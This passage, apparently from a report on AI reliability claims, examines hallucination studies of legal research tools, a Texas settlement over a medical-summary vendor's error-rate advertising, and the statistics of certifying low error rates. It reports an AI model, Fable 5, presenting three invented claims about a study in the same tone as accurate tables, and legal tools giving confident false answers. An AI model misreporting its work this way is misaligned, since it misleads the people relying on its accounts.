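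$$1 - (1 - 0.21)^{350/219} \approx 0.31$$

at 350 words. Westlaw's rate was 44 percent.

The two products also tended to fail in different ways. Failure to find the best sources contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, but only 20 percent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a US Supreme Court case but gave the opposite of the court's ruling. Better retrieval would not fix an error like that, because the tool already had the right case.

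### A working link to a case that does not support the claim

In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized sleeping on state land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real and discusses that law, but the answer did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court's ruling in the case struck the law down. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have believed the law was still in force.

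The researchers also asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. Lexis+ AI returned a real case by a different judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case existed, but the answer was false.

LexisNexis can keep its promise in both examples. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told the legal technology site LawSites that "linked" means the user can open the citation through a hyperlink. If a citation has no link, LexisNexis could not validate it. The company is therefore promising that every link leads to a real document, much like Anthropic's guarantee of valid pointers. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool which linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling against school segregation, would also satisfy this promise.

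The promise still has some value, because it rules out the invented cases that got lawyers into trouble. But a buyer could easily read "hallucination-free" as applying to the whole answer.

A check on citations can make an error harder to find. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. In many answers, its AI tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red flag. If so, it kept the false statement but removed the citation that would have warned the reader.

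### The wrong product, then a worse result

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI, a general legal research tool, with Ask Practical Law AI, which has access to far fewer documents. LawSites called this an apples-to-oranges comparison. It also noted that the researchers had disputed a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", although that claim was about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which the first version did not test.

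The choice of tool mattered in one of the first version's examples. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) recounts that Ask Practical Law AI was asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that established a right to same-sex marriage. Ginsburg did not dissent, but the tool attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert, who works at a law firm, asked the Westlaw tool the same question, and it corrected the false premise.

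The criticism was fair, but Thomson Reuters was partly responsible for the problem. The researchers had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool, and the company refused until after the first version of the study came out. The researchers added the Westlaw results on 30 May. The Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the tool the company had called unsuitable for the test. LexisNexis had meanwhile used the first version in its marketing, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

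Both companies disputed the rates. Pfeifer told LawSites that LexisNexis's own analysis found far fewer hallucinations, that the researchers had used a wider definition, and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. In a reply to the updated study, Thomson Reuters reported that the Westlaw tool was about 90 percent accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study found more errors partly because it included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

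The study's counts do little to support that explanation. The false-premise questions and the requests for simple facts are the most likely to be unusual, but Westlaw's tool hallucinated on only 10 of those 52. Excluding them raises its hallucination rate from 33 to 37 percent. It also hallucinated on 9 of the 20 questions about well-established legal rules, while GPT-4 hallucinated on only one.

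Thomson Reuters has a stronger case when it says that the study does not measure what its customers experience. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and state that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. They were testing the marketing claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and a hard test is appropriate for that. Thomson Reuters' own figure also implies that about one answer in ten was inaccurate.

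### How much harm a wrong citation does

Mike Dahn, who led product management for Westlaw, made a better objection two months later in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024). He argues that a single error rate treats a long, useful answer with one minor slip the same as an answer that is entirely wrong. The study's marking scheme does treat them the same. Dahn would also replace "hallucination" with "error", because many people take a hallucination to mean only an invented source.

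Dahn considers a wrong citation in an otherwise correct answer fairly harmless, since a lawyer who reads the cited case will notice the problem. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Which view is right depends on whether lawyers read the cited cases. Dahn accepts that they must, and writes that users would have to check every answer even if only 1 percent contained errors.

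Some users do not check the output carefully enough. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with a recent version of CoCounsel. The lawyer had left the checking to staff. The brief cited real legal authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. A program that searched the cited cases for the quoted words could have caught the false quotations but not the misleading arguments. One case cannot show how often the current product makes errors.

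### Tests of newer legal tools

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has since tested newer products. Its first legal report, in February 2025, included CoCounsel and three other tools but covered tasks such as summarizing documents, not legal research. LexisNexis withdrew and told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

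In October 2025, Vals AI published a comparison of three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and human lawyers on 200 questions about US law. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four AI products scored higher than the lawyers and within four points of one another, with Counsel Stack first.

This suggests that AI tools for legal research have improved a lot, and that a specialist product may now have only a small advantage over a general one. It does not support a promise of no hallucinations, since a tool can beat lawyers and still make errors. It also does not update the earlier figures for Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, because neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part.

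A third large supplier, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after a test, those with poor scores have the most reason to do so. The published scores as a group would then make the market look better than it is, even if each score is correct.

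### Pieces Technologies and the severe hallucination rate

Some vendors advertise a very low rate of serious errors instead of promising none. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In a press release about its first million summaries, the company also referred to its "hallucination guarantee" and said it was on track for less than one severe error per million.

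In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), at least four major hospitals were using the company's software. The investigation found that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces agreed to disclose the accuracy of its products truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them.

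Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that the agreement did not mention safety and dealt only with how it reported hallucinations under its own severity scale. The company had developed that scale because no industry-wide one existed for hospital summaries. The agreement carried no financial penalty and expires after five years, or sooner if the attorney general agrees to end it.

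Separating severe errors from minor ones is sensible. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a summary that wrongly says a patient's wife is vomiting, an error that probably will not affect the patient's care. A system that makes more errors overall may be better if fewer of them are harmful.

But a rate of severe errors depends on who decides what is severe. Suppose reviewers find 2,000 errors in 100,000 summaries. They might count only one as severe if a severe error must lead to the wrong treatment, but 200 if any error about a drug or a diagnosis qualifies. The rate also depends on how many errors the reviewers find. Confirming a rate as low as the advertised one would require carefully checking hundreds of thousands of summaries.

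Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Even if the advertised rate of just under 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries was right, that would mean up to about 54 severe errors. The settlement shows that a regulator doubted the rate, but the attorney general's announcement gave no corrected one, so it doesn't show how often the summaries were wrong.

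Magesh and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission warned companies in 2023 about AI claims that lack scientific support. The Securities and Exchange Commission later charged two investment advisers with misleading statements about their use of AI, which is different from overstating a product's accuracy. Magesh and colleagues add that customers or competitors might be able to sue legal AI companies for false advertising.

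### Why outsiders struggled to check the claims

The vendors rarely defined "hallucination", and Thomson Reuters did not use the word consistently. One executive appeared to use it only for invented cases and laws, while another defined hallucinations as plausible responses that are "completely false". As with Jev, whether the claim is true depends on which definition the buyer uses. The company's newer wording is more cautious but no easier to test. Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots* says that building CoCounsel Legal on Westlaw and Practical Law "reduces hallucination risk", but does not say by how much. *Legal AI tools essential for attorneys* calls the product "Fiduciary-Grade AI", a term with no agreed measure.

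Testing was slow and expensive. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated access, so the researchers had to paste in each question by hand. They then had to read the cited cases, because an error could depend on a later ruling missing from the answer. According to Stanford HAI, even the wealthy law firm Paul Weiss produced no firm measurements after testing a legal AI product for nearly a year and a half, partly because checking the output took so much effort.

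Outsiders also need to see the test data. Thomson Reuters described how it graded answers but supported its 90 percent figure with internal tests, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the questions were or how strict the lawyers were. Magesh and colleagues published a random half of their questions, answers and marks, and kept the other half for future tests because a model might memorize published questions. The withheld half is only partly protected, because the researchers had to send every question to the vendors' systems to run the test, and the vendors may already have all of them.

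Finally, the products kept changing. Lexis+ AI's responses changed even during the study, and LexisNexis cited upgrades both when it disputed the study and when it withdrew from the Vals AI test. A score for an old version is of little use in judging a new one, but this applies equally to a vendor's own figures. The 90 percent accuracy that Thomson Reuters reported in 2024 is weak evidence about the version of CoCounsel it released in August 2025.

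## How many error-free answers a claim needs

Suppose outside experts put 300 questions to a vendor's system, check every answer and find no errors, so the vendor advertises the system as error-free. A clean test on a sample can rule out high error rates, but it cannot prove that errors are impossible. A system that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong would pass this test 74 percent of the time.

The exception is a test of every case. If the covered set is finite and the program always gives the same output for the same formal question, checking the answer to every question amounts to a proof. A computer could do this for the 52 million questions about weekly sales, given a second, reliable source of the right figures. But nobody can list every way users might word those questions.

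### The bound after a clean test

Let $p$ be the probability that the system's answer to a randomly drawn question is wrong. If $n$ answers are independent, the probability that all of them are right is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to reject any value of $p$ that would have given a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

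$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Error-free answers | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

A rate as low as the one Pieces Technologies advertised would therefore need about 300,000 error-free summaries.

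The bound on the error rate among answers depends on how many questions the system answered, not how many it was asked. If it answered only 120 of the 300 questions, that bound is 2.5 percent. The 1 percent bound still holds for the error rate across all questions, but, as with conformal thresholds, the rate among answered questions matters more to users.

The most common formula for a margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives zero when the observed error rate $\hat p$ is zero. Partly for this reason, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that resampling the test results does not help, because every resample of an error-free test is also error-free. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. A Bayesian interval that treats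 every error rate as equally likely before the test gives almost the same bound as the earlier formula for an error-free test, with $n+1$ in place of $n$.

If errors occur, the test has to be larger. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the number of trials needed to show an error rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence: 45 with no errors, 77 with one and 105 with two. For a 1 percent limit at 95 percent confidence, the numbers are 299, 473 and 628.

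### Errors that the grader misses

These bounds assume that the grader catches every wrong answer. If the grader misses a fifth of them, it detects errors at a rate of $0.8p$. If it finds no errors in 300 answers, the upper bound on $0.8p$ is 0.994 percent, so the upper bound on $p$ is 1.24 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent would take 373 answers with no detected errors, instead of 299.

Large tests usually rely on language models as graders, which can be lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small models as graders and found that 60 to 65 percent of the mistakes made by the three best were acceptances of a wrong answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that graders without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

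A grader can agree with human experts at a high rate without catching any errors. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, a grader that accepts every answer will agree with the experts on 99 percent of them. The agreement rate is also an estimate from a sample. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested systems on the EU's AI Act, and a human reviewer agreed with the model grader in all 50 sampled cases. By the formula above, the reviewer and grader could still disagree in up to 5.8 percent of all cases, well above a claimed error rate of 1 percent.

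The tester should measure how often the grader catches answers already known to be wrong. A system with no detected errors provides no such answers, so the tester can borrow them from another system. If the grader catches eight of ten borrowed wrong answers, the Wilson interval for its catch rate runs from 49 to 94 percent. At a catch rate of 49 percent, 300 answers with no detected errors would put the upper bound on the tested system's error rate at 2 percent.

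Borrowed answers may also be easier or harder to grade. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers caught, minus 1. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. A tester who measured the catch rate on the first model's answers would have learned little about the catch rate on the second's.

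Graders also raise false alarms by rejecting right answers. In a test on legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters accepted 72 percent of GPT-4o's answers, but the model grader accepted only 62.1 percent. It caught 97 percent of the wrong answers but rejected 15 percent of the right ones, some of them because they were true but not specific enough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of mistake with a formula from medical screening:

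$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{share accepted} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and $q_1$ is the share of right answers that it accepts. With the legal figures, this gives $(0.621 + 0.968 - 1)/(0.968 + 0.850 - 1) = 0.72$, as it should.

The correction works for ordinary accuracy scores but is too imprecise for a claim of almost no errors. That legal grader would reject about 45 of 300 answers from a perfect system, and the number would vary by about six from one test to the next, which is enough to hide three real errors. A better method is to have people review every answer the grader rejects. This removes the false alarms, but the tester must still allow for wrong answers that the grader accepted.

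Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared four graders from four developers. When one grader rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases.

### Questions that share a cause of error

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the 300 questions come from 30 templates, with ten questions for each. If a fault in a template would make all ten of its answers wrong, the test counts as only 30 independent checks, and the bound is 9.5 percent. The same applies to ten questions about one document, or to one question asked ten times.

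Often the answers in a group are related but not identical. A rough correction divides the number of answers by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 answers count as about 55 independent answers, and the bound on the error rate is about 5.3 percent. The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no errors, so they have to assume a value or draw only one question from each template.

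### Testing until a run comes out clean

A system with an error rate of 1 percent has a 4.9 percent chance of answering 300 questions without an error. If a builder tests 20 such versions, each on 300 fresh questions, the chance of at least one error-free run is 63 percent. If the builder reports only that run, readers cannot tell that the others happened. To allow for 20 attempts, the builder can divide the accepted 5 percent chance of passing by luck by 20, which raises the number of error-free answers needed to support a 1 percent bound from 299 to 597.

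Extending a test after a failure is a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a tester plans 299 questions, finds one error, and continues to 473 because that is the right size for a test that allows one error. A system with a 1 percent error rate can now pass with no errors in 299 questions or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 percent. Some confidence intervals stay valid however often the tester looks at the results, but they are wider than those for a test of fixed size.

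Builders usually fix the errors they find. Rerunning the same questions shows whether the fix worked on those questions, but not whether the system has improved on others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures.

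### An average that hides a bad subgroup

A bound on the average error rate does not apply to each type of question separately. To show that the error rate is at most 1 percent in each of 20 departments, a company would need 299 error-free answers from each, or 5,980 in total.

Few tests are that large. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) reports a perfect score on one type of question about ship movements, but the test had only seven such questions, so the interval for accuracy runs from 65 to 100 percent. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) looked for a confidence threshold that would keep errors below 5 percent in each of 51 languages. Certifying a language required at least 45 answers, even if none were wrong. At the strictest threshold no language had more than 26, so the method could not certify any of them.

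### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Software engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began controlling aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester would have to run it for more than a million years to expect one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

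Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a month in use, 16 days of testing can replace the million years. A question-answering system is closer to this case than to a flight-control system, because a computer can run thousands of test questions an hour. But they point out that someone must also check whether each output is right. At five minutes per answer, checking 300,000 answers would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

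Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of what a clean run predicts. For an observer with no other knowledge of the program, the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failure, after a time $t_0$ without failure, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

The chance that it will run as long again is therefore one half. If we count answers instead of hours, a system with 300 error-free answers has an even chance of getting all of the next 300 right, but only about a 3 percent chance for the next 10,000.

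An observer can reasonably expect more than the test shows only with good reasons from outside it. A builder's record provides limited support. If all eight of a builder's previous systems met their target, the same kind of reasoning gives a 90 percent chance that the ninth will. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), stressing that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. What testing can show depends on the system and the budget. By then, cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, so doubts about the reference answers had become more important.

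### What a proof can add

A system's structure can provide stronger reasons. A small deterministic component, such as the compiler in Wu's template system, may be simple enough for a builder to prove that it meets its specification. Such a proof covers every input, including those no test would have reached.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to combine such a proof with test results. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The first has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. Its target was to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second is much simpler and does not depend on software, so it may have no design faults.

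Engineers cannot normally multiply the failure rates of two systems, because an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely it is that the simple system has any fault, instead of how often it fails. Whether it has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. If $p_A$ is the probability that the complex system fails on a demand and $p_B$ is the probability that the simple one is imperfect, then

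$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.

A release check can serve as the simple system. Suppose a language model miscopies a figure from a query result in 1 percent of its drafts, and a short program blocks any draft whose figure differs from the result. If the program has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault, the probability of releasing a miscopied figure is at most 1 in 10,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 error-free answers. The argument does not work if the check is an entailment model, because such a model is far too complex for anyone to believe that it never makes a mistake. The argument also covers only miscopied figures, not queries that answer the wrong question.

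The weak point is the 1 percent chance of a fault, which is judged rather than measured. Even a checked proof can be about the wrong specification. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

A safety case is a structured argument that divides a claim into parts and gives the evidence for each. For a template system, the evidence could be a proof for the compiler, expert review for the templates, an audit for the data, and tests on real messages for the language model that interprets them. The probability of a wrong answer is then at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities.

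The claimed error rate must also allow for the chance that an assumption is wrong. Suppose tests of the interpretation step support an error rate of at most 0.1 percent, and a proof shows that the rest of the system is correct if its specification is right. If an assessor sees a 1 percent chance that the specification is wrong, and cautiously assumes that every answer would then be wrong, the upper limit on the total error rate is about 1.1 percent. Doubling the interpretation test from 3,000 error-free answers to 6,000 would lower that limit only to about 1.05 percent. Comparing the system's final figures with correct ones would be more useful, because it could also reveal a mistake in the specification.

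## Tests that could expose false confidence

Testing a system on a random sample of ordinary questions puts a bound on its average error rate, but it can miss faults that only unusual questions trigger. Testers can look for these faults deliberately with difficult questions. The results do not show how often the system errs in daily use, but one failure can refute a promise that a certain error never happens. Before the test, the tester has to write down the expected result and the promise that a different result would refute.

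### Changing the question

A boundary test uses questions that each differ from a covered question in one respect. If a system covers the weekly unit sales of any listed product in any listed store, the tester might ask for weekly sales excluding returns, sales over ten days, or sales of an unlisted product. The system should decline or ask the user to change the question. If it returns the ordinary weekly figure, it violates any guarantee that it will decline questions outside the covered set.

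A system that declines every question would pass this test, so each boundary question needs to be paired with a covered one. The system passes a pair only if it answers the covered question correctly and declines the boundary question.

A false-premise test uses questions that assume something untrue. For example, a user might ask how many phones the airport store sold in the first week of March, although the store opened in April. The database has no matching rows, and if the program displays the empty result as 0, the user will conclude that the store was open and sold nothing. A user might also ask why sales fell last week when they actually rose. Any explanation of the fall would be false, but it would not violate a guarantee that covers only figures.

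In a paraphrase test, the tester asks one covered question in several ways, such as giving the period as "last week", as exact dates and as the company's fiscal week number. If two figures differ, at least one is wrong, so the test needs no answer key. Matching figures prove less, because the system may misread every version in the same way. The tester should therefore also include small wording changes that alter the meaning, such as replacing "phones sold" with "phones in stock".

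Tests should also include follow-up questions. In an example from Wu, a user learns that a city has 20 premium-tier stores and then asks which store sold the most phones. The user could mean all the city's stores or just those 20, so the system should ask which the user means.

### Changing the evidence

A tester can also keep the question and change the documents. If a system promises to answer only from a company's handbook, the tester can delete the parental leave rule and ask how long an employee must work to qualify. A reply of "12 months" would then refute the promise, even if it is true, because the figure must have come from somewhere else. (The tester first has to make sure that no other page repeats the rule.)

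A different test adds a contradiction, such as a newer page that gives six months. The system might follow that page, point out the conflict or decline to answer, depending on what the vendor has promised. A plain "12 months" would be wrong in all three cases. *RefusalBench* (2025) generates cases like these automatically by rewriting passages to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and scores whether models decline to answer.

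Evidence can also be present but hard to find. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested this with models from six companies and 41 questions about a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. The folder contained only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition, and the whole collection in the buried condition.

The models could search the folder and run code. To decide whether a fund may buy more of a holding, for example, an analyst has to find the investment rules in force on the meeting date, the limit they set on a single holding, and the fund's current value. These are in three documents with no cross-references. Each model attempted every question three times in each condition, and each time had to give an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had used. If it used up its search budget, the program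 made it answer with what it had.

The table gives percentages of all scored attempts, with the clean condition first and the buried condition second.

| Model | Right | Wrong, answered freely | Wrong, with confidence of 90 or more | Answered after budget ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6-sol | 82.9 / 78.9 | 17.1 / 9.8 | 17.1 / 17.9 | 0 / 20 |
| Anthropic Fable 5 | 89.4 / 77.9 | 10.6 / 5.7 | 4.1 / 7.4 | 0 / 55 |
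| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | 89.4 / 80.5 | 9.8 / 19.5 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 2 / 0 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0 / 74.0 | 13.0 / 26.0 | 4.1 / 4.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Google Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85.2 / 67.5 | 14.8 / 32.5 | 14.8 / 17.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Meta Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82.9 / 74.0 | 17.1 / 25.2 | 12.8 / 17.9 | 0 / 3 |

Every model got fewer answers right when the evidence was buried, and the average number of tool calls rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2. In the buried condition, the models got 92 to 100 percent right on questions designed to need two linked look-ups, but only 38 to 71 percent on those designed to need five.

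Sánchez calls the second measure in the table "confident wrong", but it counts every wrong answer given before the budget ran out, whatever confidence the model stated. The measure next to it, calculated from the published confidence tables, comes closer to measuring false confidence, with a threshold of 90 percent. With buried evidence, Qwen3.8-Max gave wrong answers before the budget ran out in 26 percent of attempts, but it gave wrong answers with a confidence of 90 or more in only 4.1 percent. GPT-5.6-sol looks much better on the first measure and much worse on the second, partly because the first leaves out its errors after the budget ran out.

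A confidence threshold would therefore help with Qwen but not with GPT-5.6-sol. Of the 76 answers that Qwen gave a confidence of 90 or above, 93 percent were right. GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90, so a threshold at that level would remove only five.

These figures probably overstate the errors. The grading program searched each reply for the expected answer and sometimes rejected a correct one because of its form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Two questions conflicted with their source documents. The answer key for a third required a detail the question didn't ask for, which favoured the three models that included it anyway. Across all six models, 72 percent of the buried wrong answers with a stated confidence had a confidence of 80 or higher. Under a provisional regrading, that share fell to about 50 percent. Without the two faulty questions,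 only Alibaba's and Google's models had a drop in accuracy clearly larger than chance.

The audit also required the models to answer every time, so it doesn't show how often they would have declined if allowed. It doesn't show why burying the evidence caused errors, either. A tester who records which passages reached the model can tell failed searches from misread evidence.

### A citation and a receipt

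Sánchez distinguishes a citation (a pointer the model outputs) from a receipt (a pointer that a third party can verify against a frozen file). A link to a staff handbook that the company keeps editing is only a citation, but a reference to page 12 of a saved copy can be a receipt if the reader can open that copy and run the software that produced the reference.

The distinction came partly from an incident during the writing of the paper. Fable 5, which was helping to write it, presented accurate tables of results and three invented claims about the study, all in the same tone. One invented claim was that the study had not tested questions that need many steps. Sánchez noticed the problem by challenging inconsistencies in the model's account of the study's design, and the model admitted the inventions after Sánchez had checked the source documents. A single incident can't show how often this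 happens, but it shows why each statement needs its own receipt, since receipts for the tables would not have covered the claims around them.

A receipt makes checking possible, but someone still has to judge whether the file supports the statement. A program traced 420 entries in the tables of Sánchez's paper to stored files and confirmed that every one matched, yet some of those files contained the grading mistakes. The receipts showed only that Sánchez had copied the numbers correctly. The audit also doesn't score the files that the models listed, so it doesn't show how many of their answers came with good evidence.

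### Planting faults

Some safeguards rarely have anything to stop, so ordinary use reveals little about them. If a model writes an unsupported answer once in 200 drafts, 1,000 questions will produce only about five that test the release check. A tester can instead send 100 unsupported answers directly to the check and count how many it stops. This method is called fault injection, and it works best on a copy of the system.

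Testers can plant errors in the sources to check whether the system detects bad data. For example, they might change a store's weekly sales from 120 to 1,200. A system that promises only that its answers are supported by its records should return 1,200. If the system promises that its answers are true, returning 1,200 breaks that promise unless a comparison with another source flags the change first.

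A tester can plant faulty templates to check the people and programs that review them. If the vendor says its review process catches mistakes like the one that turned 20 phones into 140, the tester can mix 40 templates with similar mistakes in among normal ones. If even one gets through, the process doesn't catch them all. If the process catches all 40, it could still miss up to about 7 percent of similar faults, by the same arithmetic as for error-free answers. Real faults may also be subtler than planted ones.

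A tester can find out what the program does when the checker fails by switching the checker off, delaying its reply or making it return an empty result. If the program still releases the answer, it breaks any promise that users see only checked answers. This failure is easy to overlook because every test passes while the checker is working.

### Repeated runs and retests

If a vendor promises that the same question always produces the same query, getting two different queries from one question refutes the promise. Repeating a question can also expose wrong answers. When the film system of Knafou and colleagues gave different counts in different passes, at least one count had to be wrong.

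A few repeated runs can easily miss an occasional error. If a system misreads a question in one run out of ten, there is a 35 percent chance that ten independent runs will all miss the error.

Results apply only to the version tested. After any change to the model, templates, documents or settings, the tester should rerun the old questions to find new errors on familiar cases, then add fresh ones. Data updates matter as much as model updates, because renaming a store or starting to record returns as negative sales can make a correct template wrong.

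### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a well-known test of how often models guess. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025). *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy.

The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Its definition is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

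The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

Astra's 59 percent hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it either got wrong or declined, so it is not the share of all its answers that are false. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 177 wrong and declines 123, its hallucination rate is 177/300, or 59 percent, but only 177 of its 877 answers, or about 20 percent, are wrong.

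The model with the best overall score also guesses often. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 percent of the questions right and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It must therefore get about 12 percent wrong, which implies a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) of about 57 percent. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of only 8 percent. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate is a poor measure of how accurate its answers are. A model that gets 100 questions right, gets 72 wrong and declines 828 also has a rate of 8 percent, but 42 percent of its answers are wrong.

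AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows across many fields, so it cannot confirm or refute a guarantee about how a complete system handles a covered set of questions. A template system for sales figures would decline every question in the test and score a hallucination rate of zero, even if half its templates were faulty. The same system could use Astra to interpret users' messages and still take every figure from the database. The test is more useful for choosing a model that will answer from memory and whose answers nothing else will check.

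It also shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate on the earlier question set fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The questions had changed by the time GPT-6.2 Astra was tested, so its rate of 59 percent does not show that the newest model is worse.

OpenAI reported a much lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra than the 51 percent that Artificial Analysis found. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the launch post gave 4.2 percent, then 2 percent, then 4.2 percent again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test setup. That variation is as large as the rate itself. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test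 items. Readers therefore cannot calculate a margin of error or work out how the two companies' figures relate.

### How scores reward guessing or refusal

Accuracy alone rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, because a wrong answer costs no more than a refusal. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Wu describes TrustSQL, a 2024 benchmark for systems that write database queries, which lets the user choose how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. In simplified form, with a penalty of $c$ points, the score is

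$$\text{right} - c \times \text{wrong}.$$

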